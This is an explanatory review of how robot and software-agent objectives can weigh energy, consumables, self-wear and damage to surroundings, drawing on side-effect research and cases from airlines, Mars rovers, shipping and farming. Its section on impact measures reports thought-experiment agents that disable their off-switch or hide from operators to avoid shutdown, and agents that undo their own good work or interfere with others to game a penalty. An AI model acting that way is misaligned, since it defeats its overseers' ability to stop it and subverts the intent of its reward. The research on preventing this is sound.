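The policy might speed up wear. In this model, the policy can get a full response from a joint at half strength by doubling the command, within the joint's limits, and the extra effort does no harm. In a real gearbox weakened by worn teeth, pushing harder would probably wear the teeth faster. Shifting load to the healthier joints could help or hurt, depending on which joint would otherwise fail first and what it costs to replace.

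Making health fall with load in the simulation would be more realistic, but probably wouldn't be enough to teach the robot to take care of itself. If a gearbox lasts 10,000 hours, a 20-second trial uses up less than a millionth of its life, which is too little to noticeably affect the robot's movements. The reward would have to include a direct penalty for that wear. For a €1,000 gearbox, the penalty would be about 0.06 cents per trial, more for rough use and less for gentle use. The health estimates could instead help identify joints with so little life left that the robot should spare them.

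## Experiments on damage to the surroundings

Wear on the surroundings is harder to weigh than energy, consumables or wear on the agent itself, because the designer may not think of it until someone complains. A simulation can estimate how long a tool will last from its known shape and material, but the maker of a delivery robot seldom knows which floors it will cross, and the robot usually has no sensor that detects a scratch. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a self-driving car that avoided hitting birds on the road but lacked the information that it could edge forward to scare them off, until its developers added it. How much the wear matters also depends on the place and its owner, since a mark that spoils a parquet hall hardly matters in a loading bay.

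### Learning the penalty on the job

In *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) let an agent learn the missing penalty for damage after it is deployed. The agent puts the task first and avoiding damage second, and the slack is how much task performance the user will give up to reduce the damage.

The user can set the slack, or a program can calculate the smallest slack that avoids all the damage. It plans the task once with every action allowed and once without the damaging ones, and takes the difference:

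$$\delta = \left|V^* - \hat V^*\right|$$

Here *V*\* is the value of the best plan, and *V̂*\* is the value of the best harmless plan. If no harmless plan exists, the user has to choose a slack.

*Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) describes a test in which a simulated car crosses a grid of 15 by 15 squares. Each square costs 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. Driving fast through a puddle carries a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian is nearby. Suppose the best route has 20 squares, three of them with puddles. Slowing down for all three raises the cost from 20 to 23, so the car needs a slack (the extra cost it may accept) of at least 3 to avoid every penalty. With a slack of 2, it can slow down for only two puddles, and it should choose those with pedestrians nearby.

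In another test, a robot pushes a box across a grid of the same size. It receives a penalty of 10 for pushing the box over one surface, 5 for a second, and none for a third.

The agent doesn't know the penalties at first. It collects examples, trains a statistical model to predict the penalty in other situations, and plans again. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, extend the study and analyse how each source of examples distorts what the agent learns:

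| Source | What happens | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties | A person gives the penalty for random situations and actions | People can rarely give exact figures |
| Strict approval | A person rejects every damaging action | Mild and severe damage look the same |
| Lenient approval | A person rejects only severely damaging actions | Mild damage looks harmless |
| Corrections | A person watches, stops the agent and names a better action | All other actions in that situation look damaging |
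| Demonstrations | A person performs the whole task | Any difference from the agent's own plan looks like damage |
| Exploration | The agent sometimes tries random actions | Most examples come from near its usual route |

Corrections needed the fewest examples. Exact penalties and strict approval reduced the damage considerably with 500 queries, while lenient approval did worse because the agent never learned about mild damage. Demonstrations did not always help much, even in larger numbers, but they were better than no feedback. Trying random actions 10%, 50% or 90% of the time gave similar results. The agent explored a narrow region, but mostly the one it needed to know about.

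Strict approval became less useful when the box-pushing robot could not avoid all damage. A rejected action gets the highest penalty in the problem, so both delicate surfaces seem to carry a penalty of 10, and a robot that must cross one of them has no reason to prefer the tougher one.

Saisubramanian and colleagues also tried subtracting a weighted penalty from the task reward. This did poorly with a learned penalty, but with the true penalty it sometimes came close to the best possible result. They tried only weights between 0.1 and 0.9, so their results give little evidence about how a weight based on repair costs would perform.

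Learning was fairly easy in these tests because the penalty for pushing a box depended only on whether the robot was pushing and which of three surfaces it was on, and the robot could observe both. When Saisubramanian and colleagues hid the surface from the robot, it became worse at avoiding damage. However much feedback it gets, a robot that knows only whether it is pushing can at best learn one average penalty for pushing across all surfaces.

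Exploration doesn't reveal unknown costs either. Where mistakes are dangerous, the agent should explore in a simulator, but the designer has to program the penalty into the simulator first.

The method also assumes that damage appears immediately and that a penalty for each action captures all of it. Ordinary scuffing does add up pass by pass, but a person watching a single pass would see no damage and approve it. To judge such wear, the person needs a figure like the 3 cents per pass calculated earlier from the cost of refinishing a floor. A fixed penalty per action fails when the harm depends on a whole series of actions, as when a rut becomes dangerous only after many passes.

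Later work uses feedback more efficiently and covers more kinds of damage. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the agent chooses the form of feedback it expects to learn most from at each point. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) addresses damage that arises only when several agents act together, such as two heavy robots overloading a floor that could carry either one. The agents learned from human feedback and reduced the damage in two test domains while keeping their tasks within the slack.

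In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), people similarly compare two software agents repairing harm on a computer. They are asked to consider how thorough, focused and successful each repair was, and whether it caused new harm, such as downtime. Each vote combines all these criteria, so a vote alone can't show how much extra time a user would accept to avoid a minute of downtime.

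### Changing the floor instead of the robot

Sometimes it is easier to protect the surroundings. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, suggest that a person watch a few runs, estimate the damage and pick the change with the highest value of

$$U = N_{\text{before}} - N_{\text{after}} - C$$

where *N* is the damage penalty and *C* is the cost of the change. The robot then plans again. If the change makes the task impossible or takes the robot beyond its slack, the person undoes it.

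In a box-pushing test, dirtying a rug or knocking over a vase carried a penalty of 5. A simulated person could choose among 24 changes to the surroundings. Removing the rug cost 0.4 per unit of area, moving the vase cost 1, and most other changes, including laying a protective sheet, cost 0.2 per unit. After watching at most five runs, the person found a change that prevented the damage without altering the robot's route, even when the robot could not avoid the rug. A robot that learned from feedback did worse, but the comparison was unfair to it because its model left out the rug and it was not allowed a longer route.

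A cover can also compensate for an objective that omits floor damage. In the crate example, dragging costs 5 cents plus 10 cents of floor damage, while lifting costs 7 cents. A robot that ignores the floor damage will drag the crates. If the owner lays down a €20 mat that prevents the scratches and lasts for 2,000 drags, the mat adds 1 cent per drag, so dragging costs 6 cents in total and is the better choice. The mat also replaces damage that nobody had priced with a consumable whose price is known.

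The best change to the surroundings depends on how many agents will benefit. In a simulated road network, driving fast over a shallow pothole carried a penalty of 2 and over a deep one a penalty of 5. Filling a pothole counted as 2, while lowering the speed limit counted as 0.5 per pothole but delayed the cars. Filling a shallow pothole has no net benefit for a single fast trip, but a net benefit of 18 for ten trips. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein tested 10 to 300 cars and found that this approach reduced the total damage substantially as the number of cars grew.

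They also surveyed people about two kinds of machine and received 180 valid responses for each. About 77% would tolerate a household robot that sprayed water on the wall while cleaning the floor, and 74% would put up a protective sheet. Of those willing to put one up, 64% would pay $10 for it if the manufacturer didn't supply it, which is just under half of all respondents. The robot was imagined, and respondents did not have to spend anything.

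The approach still requires someone who notices the damage, controls the place and can predict what the robot will do. A change that suits one robot may obstruct another robot or a later task.

### Penalising change without knowing what matters

Other researchers have looked for a penalty that works before anyone identifies the damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalise an agent for making states of the world harder or impossible to reach. Their measure first needs a score for how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *y*:

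$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

*N* is the number of steps it takes under policy π, and γ is at most 1. If the agent can't reach *y*, the score is 0. Relative reachability then compares the actual state *s* with a baseline state *s′*, averaging the losses over all possible states:

$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal S}\max\left(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\right)$$

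The agent receives its task reward minus β times this figure.

The choice of baseline strongly affects how the agent behaves. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that others make. In one test world, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person, and the agent takes the dish off the belt because eating is irreversible. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues recommend the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Both branches then run forward without further action, so that the comparison includes delayed effects.

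In the main test of magnitude, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The agent can take a short route, which involves pushing the box into a corner for good, or a slightly longer one that leaves the box movable. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, fails with every baseline because both routes make an exact return impossible and so get the maximum penalty. Relative reachability penalises the corner more, since more states become unreachable. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability avoided the bad behaviour in all the test worlds.

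Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, replaces reachable states with achievable goals. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary rewards *R*ᵢ, which can be random. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the most reward of type *i* that the agent could still collect after taking action *a* in state *s*, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. The agent then maximises

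$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The baseline is again inaction at each step. The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. If it penalised only losses, an agent about to be switched off could hide from its operators without penalty, because staying on would only increase what it could achieve.

Turner and colleagues tested this in five small grid worlds, including one with a crate that the agent could wedge into a corner. Reaching the goal added 1 to the agent's score and causing the side effect subtracted 2, but the agent never observed that deduction. As few as five random auxiliary rewards prevented side effects, although none of them described the damage. When the weight λ was above 1, the agent never reached the goal, because doing so ended the trial and with it every chance of auxiliary reward.

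The learning version failed in the world with an off-switch. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on, and γ is 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 250. Waiting a step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch next step. The penalty is therefore only 1 before scaling, but it should be about 250. Turner and colleagues suggest comparing the two choices after several steps of inaction instead.

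The same problem would affect slow damage. A robot that leaks oil on a wooden floor could still wipe it up a moment later, so the leak hardly changes what the robot could achieve. If nobody wipes it up, the oil soaks in over a week, and a comparison that runs for ten steps would miss the damage.

### Scratches and broken vases

Both measures can detect irreversible breakage if the agent's model includes it. Whether they also detect slow wear, on a floor for example, depends on how the model represents the floor.

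Suppose the model gives a floor 100 levels of wear above new, the robot can't repair it, and γ is 1 in the reachability score. Each new level makes one of the 101 floor states unreachable, so relative reachability penalizes every level equally. If refinishing costs €6,000, each level accounts for €60 of that, and β has to be about €6,000 for the penalty to match. A designer who knows the refinishing cost could put it directly in the objective instead. If the model has only two states, intact and ruined, the penalty is zero until the floor is ruined.

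Now suppose the model has many separate tiles, each either clean or scratched. The first scratch makes half of all combinations unreachable, the second makes half of the remainder unreachable, and so on. The penalty is therefore β/2 for the first tile, β/4 for the second and less than β/1,000 for the tenth. The measure was meant to distinguish one broken vase from a hundred, but under these assumptions the penalty for a hundred would be only about twice the penalty for one. This fits ordinary wear poorly, because the tenth scratch usually does about as much harm as the first. A γ below 1 would change these figures, but the penalty would still depend on which states the model includes, not on what a repair costs.

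*Towards a New Impact Measure*, an early proposal for attainable utility preservation, shows that an agent can't lower its penalty by dividing an action into smaller steps, because the absolute changes over the small steps add up to at least the change over the whole. A robot that ruins a floor in a thousand passes is therefore penalized at least as much as if it had ruined it in one. But if the errors in a learned estimate of *Q* are larger than the effect of one pass, the robot may never detect the wear.

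*Towards a New Impact Measure* proposes a measure that also counts using up energy as impact, because it leaves less energy for other goals. Combined with a charge for electricity, the measure could therefore count some of the robot's own running costs twice. It could even penalise recharging, because a full battery lets the robot do more.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) rewards the agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. This brings the penalty closer to what people need from a place, but a robot's own future tasks may not reveal harm to anyone else. For example, a tracked robot can drive over a rutted floor that would stop a person with a pallet truck. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues) therefore generalises the earlier measures to count effects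 on other agents explicitly, and tests this in grid worlds. This correction is important because wear on the surroundings often affects other people. The designer still has to decide whose abilities count, and losing the use of a floor is a different harm from having to look at scratches on it.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the agent works, using conformal methods, a family of statistical techniques that limit error rates. This guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, even after a finite number of observations. The method also allows other scores in place of *Q*. Someone still has to recognise the undesirable outcomes, though, which is hard when a floor takes years to wear out.

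### Priorities that change with the place

A single order of priorities may not suit every part of a robot's route. In *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025) let the order depend on context. One of their simulated robots collects chemical samples underwater. When it carries a sample near coral, avoiding damage to the coral comes first, then delivering the sample, then saving battery. In eddy currents, saving battery comes first and protecting coral last, and everywhere else delivery comes first.

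The program works out a policy for each context as if that context applied everywhere, then takes each state's action from the policy for that state's context. The combined policy can contain loops. For example, the open-water policy might send the robot towards the coral, and the coral policy might send it back. The program therefore checks whether the robot can reach its goal from every state. If not, it recalculates the policies, starting with the least important context, until the goal can be reached from every state.

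| Simulated task | Goal reached without repair | Goal reached with repair | Goal reached with contexts learned from an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater sampling | 88% | 100% | 97% |
| Warehouse delivery | 83% | 100% | 96% |
| Taxi | 95% | 100% | 63% |

The last column shows how the robot did when it had to infer the contexts from ten expert runs. The taxi results have a wide spread around their average, about 36 percentage points. Rustagi and colleagues also tried the warehouse task on a small wheeled robot, over five trials. The robot didn't reach its goal without the repair step, but with it scored 0.90 out of 1 for avoiding slippery tiles and 0.93 for staying out of workers' narrow corridors.

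Changing priorities by location makes sense when a robot crosses both coral and bare sand. But within each context the order is strict, so near coral the robot will accept any delay to avoid the slightest damage. A penalty per scrape that is high near coral and zero over sand would also adapt to location, while letting the robot weigh damage against time and battery use. Rustagi and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that varies the weights by context, which reached the goal in 62% of the underwater trials, 94% of the warehouse trials and 99% of the taxi trials. The earlier method finds its policy with a neural network, so its failures may come from the network rather than from using weights.

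### Small worlds and invented damage

Nearly all these tests use small simulated worlds. According to *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), earlier studies of side effects mostly used simple grids in which a program can often list the value of every situation in a table. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours, so an agent that disturbs one cell can set off changes that spread for a long time. Its developers judged that the general measures needed more research before they could work in such large, changing worlds.

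*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife. It used a single auxiliary reward because learning the values of many random ones would have taken far too much experience. Each SafeLife level has many possible side effects that unfold over time, whereas the earlier grids had one each. SafeLife is therefore a better model of gradual damage, though it still doesn't model floors.

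The experimenters also decided what counted as damage and how bad it was, scoring a dirty rug at 5, a soaked pedestrian at 10 and a crate in a corner at 2. The results show whether an agent can learn or respect such penalties, but not whether a real floor would last longer. To test that, someone could run two robots, one with the penalty and one without, over identical strips of varnish until one strip wore through. If the varnish lasts 200,000 passes, as in the earlier example, and each robot makes a pass every ten seconds, the test would take just over three weeks.

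## What deployed machines and software agents show

Operators of working machines rarely have time for such tests, so they weigh energy, consumables and wear against each other using whatever evidence they have. Their records cover real wear over long periods, which no simulation provides, but the cause of a change is often hard to identify.

### The airline cost index

An airliner's flight computer picks the speeds for climb, cruise and descent using one number that the airline supplies, the cost index. Roberson (2007), a Boeing pilot, gives the formula in *Fuel Conservation Strategies*:

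$$CI = \frac{\text{time cost in dollars per hour}}{\text{fuel cost in cents per pound}}$$

One dollar per hour divided by one cent per pound is 100 pounds of fuel per hour. An index of 12 therefore means that the airline will burn up to 1,200 pounds of extra fuel to save an hour, or 20 pounds to save a minute. If *F*(*T*) is the fuel burned on a flight of *T* hours, the computer looks for the speed at which

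$$F'(T) = -100\,CI$$

At that speed, flying a minute longer would save exactly 20 pounds. The index is a weight like those in a robot's objective, but its units let an accountant check it.

A Boeing 757 with a cost index of 0 cruises at 0.778 times the speed of sound and uses as little fuel as possible. At 70 it cruises at 0.794. At 9999, the maximum, it flies as fast as its limits allow, at 0.847, and the best cruising altitude drops from about 32,800 feet to 26,800. Airlines use values between these two extremes.

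Only costs that grow with flying time belong in the numerator, and Roberson points out that many don't. An airline may pay its crews by the hour or a fixed salary, lease its engines by the hour or own them, and schedule maintenance by hours, by the calendar or by the number of flights. Suppose fuel costs 30 cents a pound, and each extra hour in the air adds $200 in wages and $160 in maintenance. The index should be 360/30, or 12. If someone also counts $990 an hour of lease payments that the airline owes whether or not the plane flies, they are using average cost instead of marginal cost, and they get an index of 45.

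Roberson reports a study of an airline that flew its Boeing 737-700s at a cost index of 45 when the best value was 12, though he doesn't say why the airline chose 45. Lowering the index to 12 would add 3 minutes to a typical 1,000-mile trip and save $1.8 million to $2.0 million a year. The saving per flight is small, even though the index was nearly four times too high, because costs are almost flat near their minimum. The fuel burned to save one more minute rises from 20 pounds at an index of 12 to 75 pounds at 45, while a minute is worth only 20 pounds of fuel. The waste averages about 27 pounds a minute, or some 80 pounds a trip, which costs about $25 at 30 cents a pound. The airline would need about 72,000 flights a year, or 200 a day, to waste $1.8 million.

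Roberson calls these savings potential, so they appear to be calculated. They also depend on the computer's model of how the aircraft burns fuel. In *Your Aircraft Are Not Flying at Maximum Fuel Efficiency*, Jeppesen warns that this certified model differs from the actual aircraft. Jeppesen (2026) also claims that real aircraft often travel farthest per pound of fuel at a slightly higher speed than the computer assumes. If so, raising the index a little above zero would save both time and fuel. The claim is plausible, but Jeppesen sells flight-planning software and so has a commercial interest in it.

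The saving also depends on whether fuel use is measured per unit of distance or per unit of time. Slides published by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, list one speed that gives the most distance per unit of fuel and a slower one that gives the most time in the air. The first suits a plane on its way somewhere, and the second suits a plane circling before landing. Similarly, a robot penalised for energy per second rather than per metre will tend to move too slowly to make a journey efficiently.

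### Taking off with less than full thrust

The cost index covers engine wear only through the hourly cost of maintenance, but engines age fastest at take-off, when they run hottest. Turbine blades stretch slowly under heat and load, and a modest drop in temperature slows this considerably. Pilots therefore often take off with less than full thrust when the runway is long enough and the plane is light enough. The plane then climbs more slowly and spends longer at low altitude, so it can burn slightly more fuel.

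An agent penalised only for fuel would use full thrust at every take-off. In an invented example, a reduced-thrust take-off burns 30 more pounds of fuel at 30 cents a pound, or $9, and saves $40 of engine life, so an airline that owns the engine gains $31. If the airline rents the engine at a flat hourly rate, the owner gets the $40 and the airline pays the $9, so the airline has a reason to use full thrust unless the contract rewards gentle use.

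Airlines don't weigh either amount against the risk of a crash. Pilots reduce thrust only as far as the plane can still take off or stop safely if an engine fails. This combines two of the rules described earlier, a hard limit for sudden disaster and a price for gradual wear.

### Curiosity's wheels

NASA's Curiosity rover landed on Mars in August 2012 on six aluminium wheels with a skin 0.75 millimetres thick, the thinnest that engineers could machine. Rankin, Patel and colleagues (2022) explain in *Assessing Mars Curiosity Rover Wheel Damage* that the designers wanted to save mass and reduce the load on the suspension during landing. The designers expected damage to the wheels, but by October 2013, after the rover had driven less than 4 kilometres, holes and cracks were appearing much faster than they had planned for.

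Investigators blamed sharp rocks fixed in the ground, which earlier rovers had not encountered, and motors that turned every wheel at the same speed whatever the terrain. A wheel climbing a rock has farther to travel than the five on flat ground. At equal speeds, those five push the climbing wheel into the rock, and a sharp point can pierce its skin.

#### Driving differently

Planners first changed how they drove the rover. They chose a route with fewer sharp rocks and typically kept drives under 30 metres, because they couldn't recognise dangerous rocks in pictures taken from farther away. They also barred the rover from navigating by itself for about three and a half years. These changes protected the wheels but slowed the rover's progress.

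They drove backwards where they could, because tests showed that this reduced wear on the front and middle wheels, although it increased wear on the rear ones. The rear wheels could take the extra wear. Even in 2021, they had less than 20 centimetres of cracks between them, while the left front wheel alone had over 3 metres. But driving backwards required extra turns, and further tests showed that steering on the spot did enough damage to cancel the benefit. The guidelines now recommend driving backwards only on difficult ground, and only if there is easy ground nearby to turn on.

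The team also rated each kind of terrain from 1 to 10 by how fast it was likely to crack the wheels, using tests on Earth and measurements from Mars. It first rated one common kind of bedrock 6 to 10, then cut that to 2 to 6 after another 6 kilometres of data. Reclassifying the terrain later didn't predict damage any better, and the team stopped using the ratings to estimate future damage. Within one class of terrain, the rate of damage depended too much on which stones the wheels happened to hit for the ratings to predict it, though giving wear a different weight in different places is a good idea in principle.

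#### Traction control

The other remedy was new software, described in *Terrain-adaptive wheel speed control on the Curiosity Mars rover* (Toupet, Biesiadecki and colleagues, 2019). The program estimates the slope under each wheel from the rover's rotation and the angles of its suspension. It then calculates how fast each wheel would turn if none slipped. The motors already run at their top speed, so the program can't speed up a climbing wheel and slows the others instead.

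Toupet and colleagues tested the program on a lighter copy of the rover that weighs about as much on Earth as Curiosity does on Mars. On fairly easy ground, the load fell by 19% on the leading front wheels and 11% on the leading middle wheels. On harder ground, the reductions were smaller but consistent. On some rocks, a middle wheel rose into the air and stayed there, which put more load on the wheels still on the ground. The engineers added a routine to bring it down.

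The program lengthened drives less on Mars than in tests on Earth, where they took up to 25% longer. On Mars the rover moved about 10% more slowly, but whole drives took about 5% longer because it spends less than 40% of a long drive moving. It usually stops after every metre to take pictures and work out its position. The program added less than 3% to the processor's load and nearly doubled the data recorded about each drive.

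Curiosity has no sensors for the load on its wheels, so Toupet and colleagues used the motors' current as a stand-in. They compared about 3.6 kilometres of driving before the change with the same distance after it and report that the average current fell by 18.7%. That is hard to explain, because no single wheel's current fell by more than 12.4%. The six wheels' reductions average only about 7%, so the two calculations must weight the data differently. In a comparison of one kilometre before and one after, on the same kind of fractured rock, the current fell by 8.3%, even though the second kilometre was steeper. A reduction of 7% or 8% therefore seems more believable than 19%.

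Current is also a poor guide to the damage. The team measured the cracks over almost the same periods:

| Wheel | Fall in current | Fall in rate of crack growth |
|---|---|---|
| Left front | 9.7% | 28.6% |
| Right front | 12.4% | 81.6% |
| Left middle | 1.4% | 47.6% |
| Right middle | 3.6% | −3.8% (a rise) |

On the left middle wheel, the current hardly changed while crack growth nearly halved. On the right middle wheel, the current fell slightly more but the cracks grew a little faster, by less than the probable measurement error. One likely reason for the mismatch is that average current reflects the whole drive, while a single sharp stone can start a crack in a second.

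#### How much the software achieved

The cracks grew more slowly on three of the four wheels after the software changed, but the terrain and the direction of driving changed too. About a third of the route was ridged ground before the change, and about half was pitted afterwards. The share of backward driving rose from 4% to 15%, which alone should have reduced wear on the front and middle wheels.

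Engineers had also predicted that ten of the raised treads across a single wheel would be broken by 19.6 kilometres, but by then the worst wheel had two broken treads. Toupet and colleagues call this anecdotal evidence that the traction control software helps. But according to Rankin and colleagues, damage had been running below predictions since about 11 kilometres, when the rover reached softer rock, and the software came into regular use only after 16 kilometres. They also report that the cracks grew roughly linearly over the last 15 of the 26 kilometres driven by 2021, which includes about 5 kilometres before the software was in regular use. They rate steering round sharp rocks as the most effective measure and find it hard to separate the effect of traction control from that of easier ground.

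Curiosity's wheels have lasted. JPL, the NASA laboratory that runs the rover, judged in *Marking 13 Years on Mars* (2025) that they had years of travel left after 35 kilometres. Thompson reported in *Curiosity Blog, Sols 4954–4960* (July 2026) that the rover had driven more than 37 kilometres and that engineers still check the ground for blocks that could damage the wheels.

Energy may now be scarcer than wheel life. The rover's nuclear power source weakens every year, so the rover drives less and its wheels last more years. The likelier the power is to run out before the wheels do, the less weight the team should give to wheel wear. Much of the rover's energy, like a light robot arm's, is used just to stay switched on. The team now saves energy mainly by combining tasks, such as driving while sending data to an orbiter, so that heaters and instruments are on for less time.

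A full set of pictures to measure wheel wear takes 2 to 2.5 hours, and the rover has to unfold and fold its arm between short drives. The team therefore asked for sets less often as the damage slowed, going from about every 100 metres to every kilometre. The next rover, Perseverance, has wheel skin more than twice as thick, and its wheels showed no damage in the first eight months.

### Ships that sail slowly

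The power a ship needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so the fuel it burns per mile rises with the square. Sailing 20% slower cuts fuel per mile by 36%. The owner then needs 25% more ships to carry the same cargo in a year, but the fleet still burns 36% less fuel. Many container lines adopted this practice, called slow steaming, when trade collapsed in 2008 and 2009 and left them with spare ships.

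Up to a point, the engine also benefits from the lighter load. But large marine diesels work best at high load. If one runs for weeks at low load, the fuel may burn incompletely, and soot and oil build up in the turbocharger and exhaust. The cylinder walls can also get cool enough for acid from sulphur in the fuel to condense on them. Fuel use is therefore a fair guide to engine wear only while the load stays high enough.

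A common remedy is to run the engine hard at intervals to burn off the deposits. Suppose a ship burns 100 tonnes of fuel a day at full speed and 51 tonnes when it sails 20% slower. An hour at full speed burns 4.2 tonnes. Covering the same distance at the slower speed takes 75 minutes and burns 2.7 tonnes, so the fast hour uses 1.5 tonnes more. A day of slow steaming saves 29 tonnes compared with sailing the same distance at full speed, so one fast hour a day gives up about 5% of the saving. An agent that minimised only fuel would never do this, though it is probably worthwhile if it keeps a turbocharger clean.

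### Heavy machines on soft soil

Limiting one easily measured quantity may not be enough to protect the ground under a machine. Tractors and harvesters have grown much heavier, and manufacturers have fitted larger tyres to keep the pressure on the surface about the same. Keller and Or, in *Farm Vehicles Approaching Weights of Sauropods Exceed Safe Mechanical Limits for Soil Functioning* (2022), found that stress deeper in the soil has still risen with machine weight.

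A standard formula for elastic ground shows why. If a load presses with an even pressure *p* on a circle of radius *a*, the vertical stress at depth *z* below its centre is

$$\sigma(z) = p\left[1-\left(1+\frac{a^2}{z^2}\right)^{-3/2}\right]$$

Near the surface, *z* is small compared with *a*, and the stress is close to *p*. Deep down, it is nearly proportional to *pa*², which means to the total load. Suppose a wheel carries 3 tonnes on 0.3 square metres, a pressure of about 100 kilopascals. If the load doubles and a larger tyre doubles the contact area, the surface pressure is the same, but the stress below is not:

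| Depth | 3 tonnes on the wheel | 6 tonnes on the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | 100 kPa | 100 kPa |
| 10 cm | 97 kPa | 99 kPa |
| 50 cm | 38 kPa | 57 kPa |
| 1 m | 13 kPa | 23 kPa |

Real soil is not elastic, and tyres press unevenly, so the exact figures will differ. But a designer who measured only surface pressure would see no change while the stress half a metre down rose by 50%. A plough loosens the top layer, but *Design, simulation, and experimental study of hydrostatic drive system*, a paper on a farm vehicle built to reduce compaction, describes deep compaction as difficult to repair. Compacted soil lets through less water and air and fewer roots.

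*Machinery for potato harvesting*, a review, describes a modelling study of which machine size best limits soil compaction while still getting the work done. A fleet of medium-sized autonomous machines did best, provided that they always drove along the same lanes. Fixed lanes help because the first pass over a strip usually does most of the compacting, so spreading wheel tracks across a field does more harm than reusing the same strips. A flat penalty per pass would not reflect this, because it would weigh the tenth pass over a strip as heavily as the first.

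Potatoes are an exception, because a harvester has to drive over the rows it digs up. In the model, even light vehicles compacted the soil beyond the critical density, so the review calls for different harvesters, not just smaller ones.

Soil damage also depends on the shape of the contact with the ground. *Green Assets of Equines in the European Context of the Ecological Transition* notes that hooves compact soil in separate, shallow spots, while tyres leave continuous tracks of deep compaction. It also reports a comparison from the hills of northern Italy in which a donkey prepared 331 square metres of land per kilogram of carbon emissions and a machine prepared 19. The comparison leaves out the farmer's time, and saving that time is a large part of why farms use tractors.

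### What a software agent uses up

The four costs also apply to software agents built on language models, though their sizes are very different:

| Cost | What it consists of | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Electricity for computation and cooling | The company running the model |
| Consumables | Tokens (the pieces of text that providers charge for), paid tool calls, monthly allowances | The user |
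| Wear on itself | Almost nothing | – |
| Wear on the surroundings | Load on websites, and the time of maintainers and reviewers | Other people |

#### Energy and tokens

Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines. At €0.25 per kWh, that electricity costs 0.006 cents. An agent that made 200 such calls would use 48 watt-hours, or 1.2 cents of electricity. A real agent would probably use more, because its calls tend to be much longer than the ordinary chat prompts behind Google's figure.

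They get longer as the job goes on. At each step the model usually receives the record of all earlier steps. If every step adds *k* tokens to the record, the number of tokens the model reads over *n* steps is

$$k(1+2+\dots+n) = \frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

If an agent adds 1,000 tokens to its record at each step and the model rereads the whole record every time, after 200 steps the record is 200,000 tokens long and the model has read 20.1 million tokens. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, that reading costs about $20. The last step costs 200 times as much as the first, so an agent deciding whether to check one more file late in a job should consider the cost of that step rather than the average. Doing the job in half as many steps would cut the reading cost to about a quarter. In practice, the cost usually grows less steeply, because providers often charge less for text the model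 has recently processed and an agent can shorten its record by summarising it.

An agent's use of resources depends partly on software outside the model. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a model plus a harness, the software that controls what the model sees, runs its commands and checks the results. They argue that success and efficiency both come from the combination. The same model can therefore use more resources in one harness than in another, so measurements of the model alone are a poor guide to how much the agent will use.

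#### The cost of a finished task

Operators mostly care about the cost of a finished task, not of an attempt. If an attempt costs *c*, checking its result costs *h* and each attempt succeeds with an independent probability *p*, a finished task costs on average

$$\frac{c+h}{p}$$

Suppose one agent costs 5 cents an attempt and succeeds 20% of the time, and another costs 20 cents and succeeds 90% of the time. Without checking, they cost about the same per completed task, 25 cents for the first and 22 for the second. If a person paid €30 an hour spends two minutes checking each attempt, the costs rise to €5.25 and €1.33. In that case the reviewer's time costs far more than the tokens, so an agent that saves tokens at the expense of accuracy wastes money.

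Tests of agents seldom count that time. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent can complete a task but need supervision that the score doesn't record, or leave effects that the user has to undo. They studied 73,093 Reddit posts by people who had used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. A language model classified each post by what the user cared about and whether they got it. Users got what they cared about in 67.7% of posts where the outcome concerned how well the agent did the task, and in 34.7% of posts where it concerned a burden on resources. Of the 18 aspects of the agent that the researchers compared, resource metering had the lowest satisfaction rate.

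People who run out of tokens have more reason to post about tokens than people who don't, so these percentages don't measure how often agents cost too much. The classification also contains errors, and Ma and colleagues checked it on the same 400 posts they had used to develop the categories. Still, the results are good evidence that running costs are a common complaint among people who use an agent for everyday work.

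#### Load on other people's websites

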